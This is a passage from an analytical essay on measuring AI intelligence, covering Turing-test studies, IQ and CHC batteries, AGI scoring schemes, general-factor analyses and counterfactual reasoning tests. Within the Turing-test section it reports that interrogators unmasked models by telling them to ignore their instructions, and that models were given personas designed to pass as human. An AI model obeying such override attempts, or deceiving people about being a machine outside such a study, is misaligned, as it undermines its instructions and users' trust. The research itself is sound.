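Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. They tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before, and interrogators still could not pick out the person more often than chance. GPT-5's 59 per cent is well below GPT-4.5's 76 per cent with the same kind of participants, but the model and the time limit both changed, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The comparison is cleaner for Llama, which was tested at both lengths. Its rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent with the extra time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

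Other work also gives little evidence that length alone makes a model easier to detect. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real online group discussions from simulated ones. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and the discussion's length had no significant effect.

The most recent test took place in May 2026 and ran for longer still. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had Finnish volunteers question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, with no time limit. They preregistered a prediction that the model would fail. Finnish makes up a small part of most training data, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The researchers also let the model write its own persona, to reduce their influence on its performance. The persona's instructions were to seem like an ordinary person and not to seem intelligent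 or helpful.

The model passed, with judges right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. In 23 assessments, judges took everyday spoken Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two. One judge asked what advice each candidate would give their ten-year-old self. The human candidate gave the more specific answer, recommending taking up exercise and buying Bitcoin at eighteen, but the judge took the model to be the human because it had left out a comma and used a casual verb form.

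This result needs some caution because Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if judges did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small study. With 36 games, the data are compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. The researchers also told the model how long the person's answer was, so that length would not give the model away, and they acknowledge that this may have helped it.

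Judges can still recognise machines under some conditions. Undergraduates in San Diego did better than the Prolific group, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life. In both groups, interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the candidate to ignore its instructions. Voices are also harder to fake than text. In a speech version of the test, *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly judged 84 per cent of the conversations between a person and a machine.

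Few studies have used expert questioners. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting the models, but they did not recruit specialists in AI or psychology and suggest this for future work. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier experiment among rock climbers that comes closer. The model produced the right slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge needs experience of the subject to notice that, and most judges in these studies had no specialist subject.

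### An hour's talk, and what Patel expected from it

Amodei's 2023 forecast concerned an hour's conversation, but a well-known bet requires longer ones. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews one machine and three people for two hours each, and the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge therefore has eight hours of interviews, whereas a judge in San Diego had only eight text messages to go on.

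No published experiment appears to have met either standard. The Finnish games come closest in length, at 30 to 100 minutes, but participants spent part of that time answering someone else's questions, and a typical judge asked only five. That gives a judge far less evidence than an hour of continuous conversation would. Jones and Bergen mention tests lasting one or several hours only as possible future research.

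Amodei's wording also allows a looser test, in which someone who knows they are talking to a machine finds, after an hour, that it discusses most subjects as well as an educated person. By that test the forecast has probably come true, and the models' knowledge is if anything too wide. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that they knew more than he did about samurai, baseball and electronics. If the forecast means that a questioner could not tell a model from a person after an hour, it remains unproven, and a model would need a persona to have a chance of passing.

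Patel returned to the forecast in that interview, using the stricter wording, and told Amodei that it had been right. This was one experienced user's judgement, not the result of an experiment. But Patel said he felt "unsatisfied", because he had assumed in 2023 that a system able to pass for an educated person would also be able to automate large parts of white-collar work, and that had not happened. He still paid people for text-only tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, where he thought models did "a seven-out-of-ten job".

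Passing for an educated person is different from being able to replace one. Amodei expected models to manage the first without the second because, as he told Patel in 2023, some work demands exceptional skill and companies take time to put a model to use. Patel's assumption that the two abilities go together is natural, since in people they usually do. An employer who has talked to an applicant for an hour can guess fairly well how she will handle office work.

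The point about skill helps explain why a fluent model might not transform a research laboratory. It does less to explain Patel's disappointment, because most office work doesn't require anyone to outperform the best in the world.

The practical difficulties apply more widely. Amodei gave the example of a chatbot that could in principle do everything a company's customer-service system does. Even after seeing a demonstration, the company still has to decide where the chatbot fits among the staff and how people will work with it. In 2026 he also gave the example of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. An individual developer can start using it at once, while a large firm first needs approval from its lawyers and security staff and a plan for introducing it to thousands of people.

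Patel called this explanation "cope", meaning an excuse for things the models can't do. He argued that hiring people is slow and risky, yet companies do it all the time because people are useful. If models could really do the work, he thought, they should be easier to take on than new staff, because a model can read a firm's entire message history in minutes, and a company that has vetted one copy can use as many as it likes. His argument is strong against anyone who blames the whole gap on slow companies, but weaker as a prediction about timing, since a firm that knows how to hire people may not know how to reorganise a department around software.

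Conversation also hides weaknesses that matter at work. In 2023 Amodei himself said that models made silly mistakes and were poor at correcting their errors or carrying out extended tasks. In a conversation, the other person does much of this work for the model by choosing the next question, noticing when an answer makes no sense and keeping track of the purpose. An employee with a week to prepare a report has to do all of that alone. Patel's explanation was that models do not learn a job over months the way his video editors do.

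### Do readers supply the mind?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doubts that holding a good conversation shows any understanding on a language model's part. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she and her co-authors argue that people make sense of language by working out what the writer believes and intends. People do this automatically, even when the text comes from a program with no beliefs or intentions, so readers supply much of the coherence they find in it.

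Bender had illustrated the idea a year earlier with another linguist, Alexander Koller. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies with general praise, which the islander takes for a considered opinion. Then a bear attacks, the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

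The bear example has turned out to be a poor forecast about language models, since current models readily give sensible answers to such questions. But Bender's claim about readers does not depend on that forecast, because an islander who received good advice would still be assuming that the sender knew what a bear was.

ELIZA's results seem to support her, because interrogators took a program with no understanding for a person in 23 per cent of games. When Jones and Bergen read the transcripts, however, they found that many interrogators had chosen ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Those interrogators were relying on a mistaken theory of how chatbots behave. The three-party design also limits the problem. A reader inclined to see a mind behind any text will see one behind both sets of messages, so that inclination cannot explain why interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over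 the person so often, though it could still explain why they credited either of them with a mind.

Turing anticipated this kind of doubt. He wrote that, strictly speaking, the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person, and that instead of arguing about it we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. We judge whether a colleague understands a contract by what she says about it, without inspecting her brain. According to this argument, if a machine's answers are as good, denying it the same credit is a double standard.

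Segersven and Henttonen add that imitation takes more competence than critics suppose. In earlier research with the same kind of game, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass as members of the Finnish majority. A system that does something similar has learned a great deal about how Finns talk and live, whatever else it lacks. Two philosophers and two colleagues from other fields go much further, arguing in a *Nature* commentary that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

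Turing's comparison with other people is fair, but it leaves out how much we know about them before they speak. A colleague has a body and had a childhood, and she learned the word "bear" from people pointing at pictures of one. We already have so much evidence that she is like us that a few sentences of conversation are usually enough. A language model learned to write in a very different way, so nearly all the evidence has to come from its conversation, and eight messages of small talk provide little.

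## Cognitive test batteries and whether abilities add up to one level

Psychologists use a battery, a set of short tests of different abilities, to learn more about a person's mind than an hour's conversation can reveal. In March 2023 Eka Roivainen, a clinical psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT part of one. He described the results in the Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*.

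Roivainen tested ChatGPT on the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most common IQ test. The test has six verbal and five non-verbal subtests, and ChatGPT could take five of the verbal ones in writing. It earned the maximum score on Information, which tests general knowledge, and on Similarities, which might ask how Harry Potter and Bugs Bunny are alike. Its definitions of words went beyond what the manual requires for full marks. It also solved every arithmetic problem and correctly answered a question about what to do if a television catches fire. From these five subtests Roivainen estimated a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9 per cent of the 2,450 Americans whose scores set the norms. The college-educated people in that group averaged 113, and only one in twenty reached 132.

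Taken literally, the result put the early 2023 version of ChatGPT far above the average graduate. But when Roivainen asked it for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it replied that it didn't have enough context to know which Sebastian he meant.

One failed riddle proves little, since clever people miss easy riddles too. The bigger problem is that interpreting an IQ score depends on how abilities correlate in people. The score gives a person's position among other people, and a psychologist can estimate it from half the test because people who do well on the verbal half usually do well on the other. Roivainen relied on that correlation when he wrote that ChatGPT seemed very intelligent by human standards, but he had no evidence that it held for a program that could not see the pictures in the non-verbal half. The same gap between score and ability weakens the argument from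 examinations.

He also left out Digit Span, a test of short-term memory for numbers, because ChatGPT lacks the brain circuits that people use for it. This may have lowered ChatGPT's score, since the numbers would have stayed in the text it was processing and it could simply have copied them.

### A map of human abilities

The most widely used account of how mental abilities relate to one another is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Suppose that people who can define many words also tend to know many capital cities, but that skill at mentally rotating shapes is less closely related to either. A factor analyst would infer that the vocabulary and geography tests draw on one ability and the shape test mostly on another.

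CHC arranges the abilities found this way in a hierarchy. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze by eye. The middle level contains broad abilities, including memory, visual processing and speed, and the top level is a single general factor, known as *g*. Two of the broad abilities come from a distinction Raymond Cattell drew. Crystallized ability is acquired knowledge and skill, while fluid ability is reasoning about problems a person has not met before. A retired lawyer may have more crystallized ability than her granddaughter but less fluid ability.

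The Wechsler subtests that ChatGPT took depend heavily on crystallized ability, and two of them, Vocabulary and Information, test little else. Its score of 155 therefore came largely from the part of the test best suited to a language model.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence has strong support, and almost all major individually administered intelligence tests have moved towards it since the late 1990s. But all that support comes from testing people. The theory describes which abilities vary together in humans, and a machine built differently could be good at half the skills in a broad ability and very bad at the rest.

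### The well-educated adult as a standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to apply CHC to language models. Its authors include AI researchers with very different views on how close AGI is, as well as Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed CHC. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", a standard close to the one in the graduate claim, and tests for it ability by ability.

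They chose ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. The table gives typical questions and the marks of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Ability | What a question might ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The aims of the Congress of Vienna; what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | The warranty period stated in a long document; the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
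| Mathematics | Answers to problems from simple arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | A travel plan that meets several conditions; a sorting rule worked out from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Four nonsense words in alphabetical order; a detail from a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | The name of someone met yesterday; a shopping list mentioned earlier | 0 | 0 |
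| Long-term memory retrieval | Many uses for a pencil; facts recalled without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | The odd one out among pictures; a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | A transcript of a talk; whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | As much copied text as possible in a minute; a quick reaction to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

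The total rose by 30 points between the two models. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored did not have. Reasoning contributed seven and mathematics six. The lack of sight and hearing also explains much of GPT-4's low mark for working memory. It earned both of the points available for text and lost the other eight on sounds, pictures and combinations of the two. Its zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which is tested largely with written problems, is better evidence than those losses of whether GPT-4 could reason on paper like a graduate.

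Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. This part tests whether a model can learn something and use it later, such as how yesterday's draft of a novel ended or a format for balance sheets agreed earlier in the week. Users work around the problem by putting whole archives into the text that the model reads before each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to compensate for a missing ability. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They regard web search as another contortion, because it compensates for models' tendency to invent facts. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts.

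The scores are less exact than they look. The definition lists tasks but doesn't specify a fixed set of questions for testing them. The grader decides whether a model can do each task, using the best tests available at the time, so another grader could reach a different total. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, made to reward breadth.

A score of 100 represents mastery of everything in the battery, which according to the paper is more than having a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat, so they would also score below 100, and a total of 57 therefore doesn't mean 57 per cent of a graduate's ability. Knowledge is also capped at ten points, two of them for history, so GPT-5 could know far more history than any historian and still get only those two points.

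In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5, so 57 is probably too low for the best of them, but the group has not published scores showing how much too low it is or whether the best models still score zero for memory.

### Adding up the marks

Adding the ten marks together lets a model offset a weakness with a strength, since a point for mathematics counts as much as a point for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that a system scoring 90 in total but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

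Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a better way to combine the marks. He converts each mark into a percentage, so that 7 out of 10 becomes 70, and combines the percentages with a generalized mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives the same total as adding up the marks. The lower *p* is, the more the weak scores count. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

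The geometric mean multiplies the marks together, so a single zero makes the result zero, as it does for both models. The table applies each method to the published marks. Its last column shows the results for a hypothetical GPT-5 with 30 per cent for memory storage and no other change, an example that Fourati also uses.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
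| Ordinary average | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 | – |

Fourati's own measure is the average of all the generalized means with *p* between −1 and 1. He thinks the ordinary average overrates uneven systems, while the strictest methods hide real progress by giving almost every system a zero. GPT-5 scores 24 on his measure, compared with 58 on the ordinary average. Depending on the method, the same set of marks can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to the standard, about a quarter of the way, or at zero.

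Nearly all of this disagreement comes from GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage, and little of it from the unevenness of its other abilities. If the memory score were 30 per cent, GPT-5's ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54, and the three kinds of mean would be within eleven points of each other.

A zero on any ability makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati nevertheless reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, because his calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working. The choice of number strongly affects the result. If a zero counted as 1 per cent, which is still a very low score, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39.

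The number of zeros depends in turn on how abilities are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing long-term memories and retrieving them as two abilities. If they had treated long-term memory as one, GPT-5 would have had 4 points out of 20 for it, no ability would have scored zero, and its geometric mean would have been about 54. Dividing abilities more finely has the opposite effect. On-the-spot reasoning has five parts, and GPT-5 failed one of them, working out a hidden sorting rule. Fourati calculates that its reasoning score would fall from 70 per cent to 19 per cent if the parts were combined by a weighted geometric mean. Anyone using a strict method of aggregation therefore needs a good argument for the boundaries between abilities, and the only boundaries available for models come from research on people.

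Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory and learning requires storing what was learned, so a serious weakness in one ability should show up in others. He adds that extreme imbalance in people usually goes with impairment. The argument is particularly good for memory. A graduate who forgot the previous day every morning might still pass an examination but could hardly keep a job, even with extra skill at calculus.

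The argument does not hold for every ability in the battery. A blind lawyer would score close to zero for visual processing, which would bring her geometric mean close to zero too. That would be an absurd measure of her intelligence. She compensates by using hearing, touch and software that reads documents aloud, and her competence is real. Models may also find ways around a gap that work well enough for a particular job. Whether a strength can offset a weakness depends on the job, and a formula that applies the same *p* to all ten abilities does not account for this difference between jobs.

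Fourati's one piece of outside evidence is that his figures are close to the models' scores on hard reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to his figure of 24 for GPT-5 than to the ordinary average of 58. His figure for GPT-4 is 7, and the model scored 6 per cent on another benchmark. But a benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, and easier puzzles would have favoured the ordinary average, so the match does not show which total is right.

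The dispute over how to combine the scores matters less than it seems for deciding whether a model has reached the standard. Each ability has a maximum of ten points, so a model can get 100 on the ordinary average only with full marks in everything, and then every other method also gives 100. The methods give different scores only to systems that fall short. A system with full marks for nine abilities and nothing for the tenth would score 90 on the ordinary average, under 40 on Fourati's measure and zero on the geometric mean. An employer would still need to know which ability was missing, and none of these scores identifies it.

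### The general factor in people and in models

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that a person has a general level of intelligence. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different kinds of mental tests were positively correlated. People who are good at defining words, for example, tend to be better than average at solving puzzles and remembering digits. Spearman proposed that one general factor, *g*, accounted for these correlations.

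According to the evidence reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single number for each person, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores across a battery of cognitive tests. Different batteries rank people almost identically on *g*, with correlations above 0.95, and it predicts education, health and performance at work. Because of *g*, a good vocabulary is a reason to expect some skill at puzzles, and a rough overall level is a useful summary of a person's abilities.

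Psychologists disagree about what causes *g*. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. His critics point out that test scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small processes, some of them shared with other tests, or if abilities helped one another develop during childhood. On those accounts, *g* is a summary of a person's abilities and not a separate part of the mind. Either way, a person's overall level is still useful for making predictions about them, as long as the correlations hold.

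Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether such correlations hold for models. He treated 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 as the people taking the tests and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Developers don't run every model on every benchmark, so 58 per cent of the scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

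He then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. He used the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The weighted sum captured 90 per cent of the variation between models, far more than a single sum captures between people.

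That figure is misleading, as Krakauer explains, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, if children aged five to eighteen were tested on spelling, arithmetic and the long jump, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a line to the scores on each benchmark over time and used only each model's distance above or below the line. The share fell to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive. Models that are better at mathematics than expected for their date also tend to be better than expected at programming.

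The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in how much of the variation one factor captured, from 92 per cent for seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77 per cent for seven from the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising, for example by training some models to reason at length or to write code. He may be right, but two groups of seven models are a very small sample. Benchmarks also stop separating models once most of them score near the maximum, and that alone can weaken correlations. From September 2024 he had only four models with complete scores on a smaller set of four benchmarks. Their scores suggested a second factor, but when he compared his larger groups of models with randomly shuffled data, only the first factor was ever stronger than chance would produce.

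He also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he removes the general factor, which he interprets as a sign of trade-offs between skills. The average remaining correlation, −0.24, is weak evidence for that. When five tests contribute almost equally to a general factor, removing it makes the remaining scores sum to roughly zero, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the tests measure. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, while arithmetic and science correlate negatively.

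Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has more varied data and combines it into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best fit the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index, then based on 39 benchmarks, reproduces models' scores well. A principal component analysis of the same data found one large component that accounts for about half of the variation. The benchmarks with the most weight in that component include science questions, programming, computer-aided design and games.

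Half is much less than Krakauer's 77 or 90 per cent, probably because his five benchmarks are more alike. All five are sets of short written problems with answers that a program can check. *g* also accounts for about half in people, but the comparison means little because the share depends on which tests are in the battery and how alike they are.

Epoch AI has also compared how benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for two of different types, such as mathematics and programming. The gap is small, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in a different subject nearly as well as its rank on another benchmark in the same subject. This is the best evidence for a general level of ability. Epoch warns, as Krakauer does, that comparing old models with new ones raises all these correlations.

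A second, much smaller component was on the borderline of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak in vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the analyst named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The analyst sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming without its models also becoming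 exceptional at advanced mathematics.

In the deep world, a model's graduate-level scores on known tests would be good evidence of graduate-level ability on a task that no developer had prepared for, while in the contingent world they would be evidence about the tasks that developers had paid to improve. To distinguish the two, Epoch's analyst suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general component, but concedes that outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

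Earlier evidence suggests that the general factor in models reflects learning more than reasoning. In a 2024 study described by Krakauer, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. They thought this factor resembled crystallized ability, found little sign of fluid ability, and proposed calling it general achievement instead of general intelligence. The study predates most of the models trained to reason at length, so its conclusion may not hold for current ones.

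Even a strong general factor among models would not place them on a human scale, because it describes how models differ from one another. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. But whether GPT-5 ranks above a graduate depends on the weights, because GPT-5 would beat most graduates at mathematics and any healthy graduate would beat it at remembering what happened yesterday.

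### Mental ages for machines

A mental age is the age at which an average child performs as well as the person tested. The measure works for children because they acquire abilities in roughly the same order. A child who can do long division can almost certainly count, so a reader can infer a good deal about what she can and can't do from a single age. Aschenbrenner's ladder from preschooler to high-schooler describes language models in the same way, and most objections to it concern whether models acquire abilities in that order.

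In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that he had given up the idea of a single scale of intelligence. The human range had turned out to be broad, he said, and models entered it at different times for different tasks. He contrasted this with diagrams, familiar in discussions of AI, that put a village idiot and Einstein close together on a long line, implying that a machine that caught up with the first would soon overtake the second. He said that this was "not really what we're seeing". He concluded that "intelligence isn't a spectrum", and that even where a spectrum made sense it was a wide one. His account is more persuasive because it contradicts his own earlier expectations. It also fits badly with his later habit of placing models at the level of a high-school or college student, unless those remarks are shorthand for an average over many tasks.

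Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, disputed the ladder directly in *AGI by 2027?* (2024). He argued that GPT-4 was not equivalent to a smart high-schooler, since it did some things better, some worse and "very few reliably". Like Kannegieter, he pointed to jobs that high-school students do, and wrote that he would not hire GPT-4 as a lifeguard or restaurant worker even if it had a robot body. He also noted that smart high-schoolers enter science fairs with their own ideas. His point about reliability is the strongest, because a restaurant manager needs to know what a waiter will get right every evening, and an average over good and bad days is of little use for that.

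Marcus also objected to Aschenbrenner's graph, which had effective compute on one vertical axis and school levels on the other, and so assumed the even steps it was supposed to establish. He called the numbers "arbitrary, verging on make-believe". Marcus later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which also compares models with an educated adult. This is consistent with his objection because the paper gives ten separate scores, which show the gaps in a model's abilities.

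In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) extends the objection about even steps to every measure of AI progress. A pupil with six marks out of ten is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than one with four. The step from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because psychologists set the spacing when they build the scale. Lewis thinks the Epoch index has the same limitation. Such a scale can rank models, but the size of each step depends on assumptions in the statistical model, so it cannot show that progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equalled progress from GPT-4 to some later model.

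Defenders of the ladder can fairly reply that it got the order right. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 153 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Someone who said in 2023 that models were at high-school level and would keep improving would have been vague about the levels but right about the direction, across mathematics, programming and science at once. If each skill were entirely separate, there would have been no reason to expect them to improve together.

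Epoch AI's index also partly supports what Marcus wrote in June 2024, that no model had improved on GPT-4 by anything like as much as GPT-4 had improved on its predecessors. Claude 3 Opus, released that February, scored only a fraction of a point higher than GPT-4, well within the margin of error. Marcus took the pause as a sign that progress was already behind Aschenbrenner's curve, but later scores show that the pause did not last.

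Ranking models in the right order does not justify labelling a level "college level". The label misleads because it leads people to expect everything that college students can usually do, including remembering last week's seminar. Epoch AI describes a value on its index as "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. A firm choosing a model to write software can look up the expected score on a programming test, which is more informative about the work it wants done than being told that the model is as clever as a graduate.

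## Being well-read and solving unfamiliar problems

A language model has read far more than any graduate, so it can match a graduate's answers while reasoning less. Equal scores therefore need not mean equal intelligence. A student who has never seen a certain kind of problem has to work it out, while a model may have seen thousands of similar problems with their solutions.

Writing new questions guards against contamination but does not fully answer this objection, because a model may still solve them mainly by recognizing a familiar type of question. High marks on written tests show what psychologists call crystallized ability but leave a model's fluid ability in doubt. People admire wide reading in a graduate, but they also expect her to handle problems that her reading does not help with.

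François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce it. If two people play chess equally well, one after a month of practice and the other after ten years, the first has shown more intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can".

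Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at AMI Labs, argued in May 2026 that current language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

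Taken literally, LeCun's standard would exclude people too, since anyone facing a new problem draws on language, counting and years of experience with other problems. Chollet avoids this problem by measuring how much experience a learner needs. But both would expect a system that relies on recall to do much worse when a task becomes unfamiliar, and researchers can test that.

### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

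In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one rule in each to create what they called counterfactual tasks. They tried to keep the reasoning about as hard as before, so that a model with a general method would do almost as well under the new rule.

One of their tasks was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 57 and 25, one starts with 7 and 5, which make twelve, or one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 5, 2 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 83, where ordinary arithmetic gives 82. Anyone who understands why carrying works can do both sums, but someone who has only memorised the ordinary results will get the base-9 sum wrong.

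GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent of such sums right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. Wu and colleagues also checked whether it understood the change by asking simpler questions, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. It answered 90 per cent correctly, so it had mostly grasped the rule but could not apply it reliably. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five of the tasks when the researchers told it to think step by step.

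| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, changed | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 0 | Lists start at position 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Placing furniture from compass directions | Normal map | Map turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
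| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Mostly true premises | Premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

The chess result is especially bad because guessing would earn 50 per cent. GPT-4 could say where the swapped pieces stood, but it did little better than guessing when it had to use that information.

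GPT-4 also did better with bases that are more common in its training data. It scored 74 per cent in base 16 and 60 per cent in base 8, both of which programmers use, but 57 per cent in base 11. Difficulty can't easily explain this order, since base 16 uses six more digit symbols than base 10.

But GPT-4 did more than recite. Including 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 to 88 per cent, and a single example raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60 to 97 per cent. Learning a procedure from one example is quite efficient by Chollet's standard, although GPT-4's training data probably included base 8 many times. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

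The researchers did not test people, which limits any comparison with a graduate. They suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if rushed, but could adapt with enough time. That seems right. A graduate new to base 9 would make mistakes, but it is hard to believe she would get three out of five sums wrong with a pencil and time to check.

### Puzzles on which reasoning models collapse

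Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, do better on hard problems than GPT-4 did. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested how far the improvement goes, using four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too.

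On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made no difference.

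Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed to solve a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained to reason, shows the same pattern that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-4.

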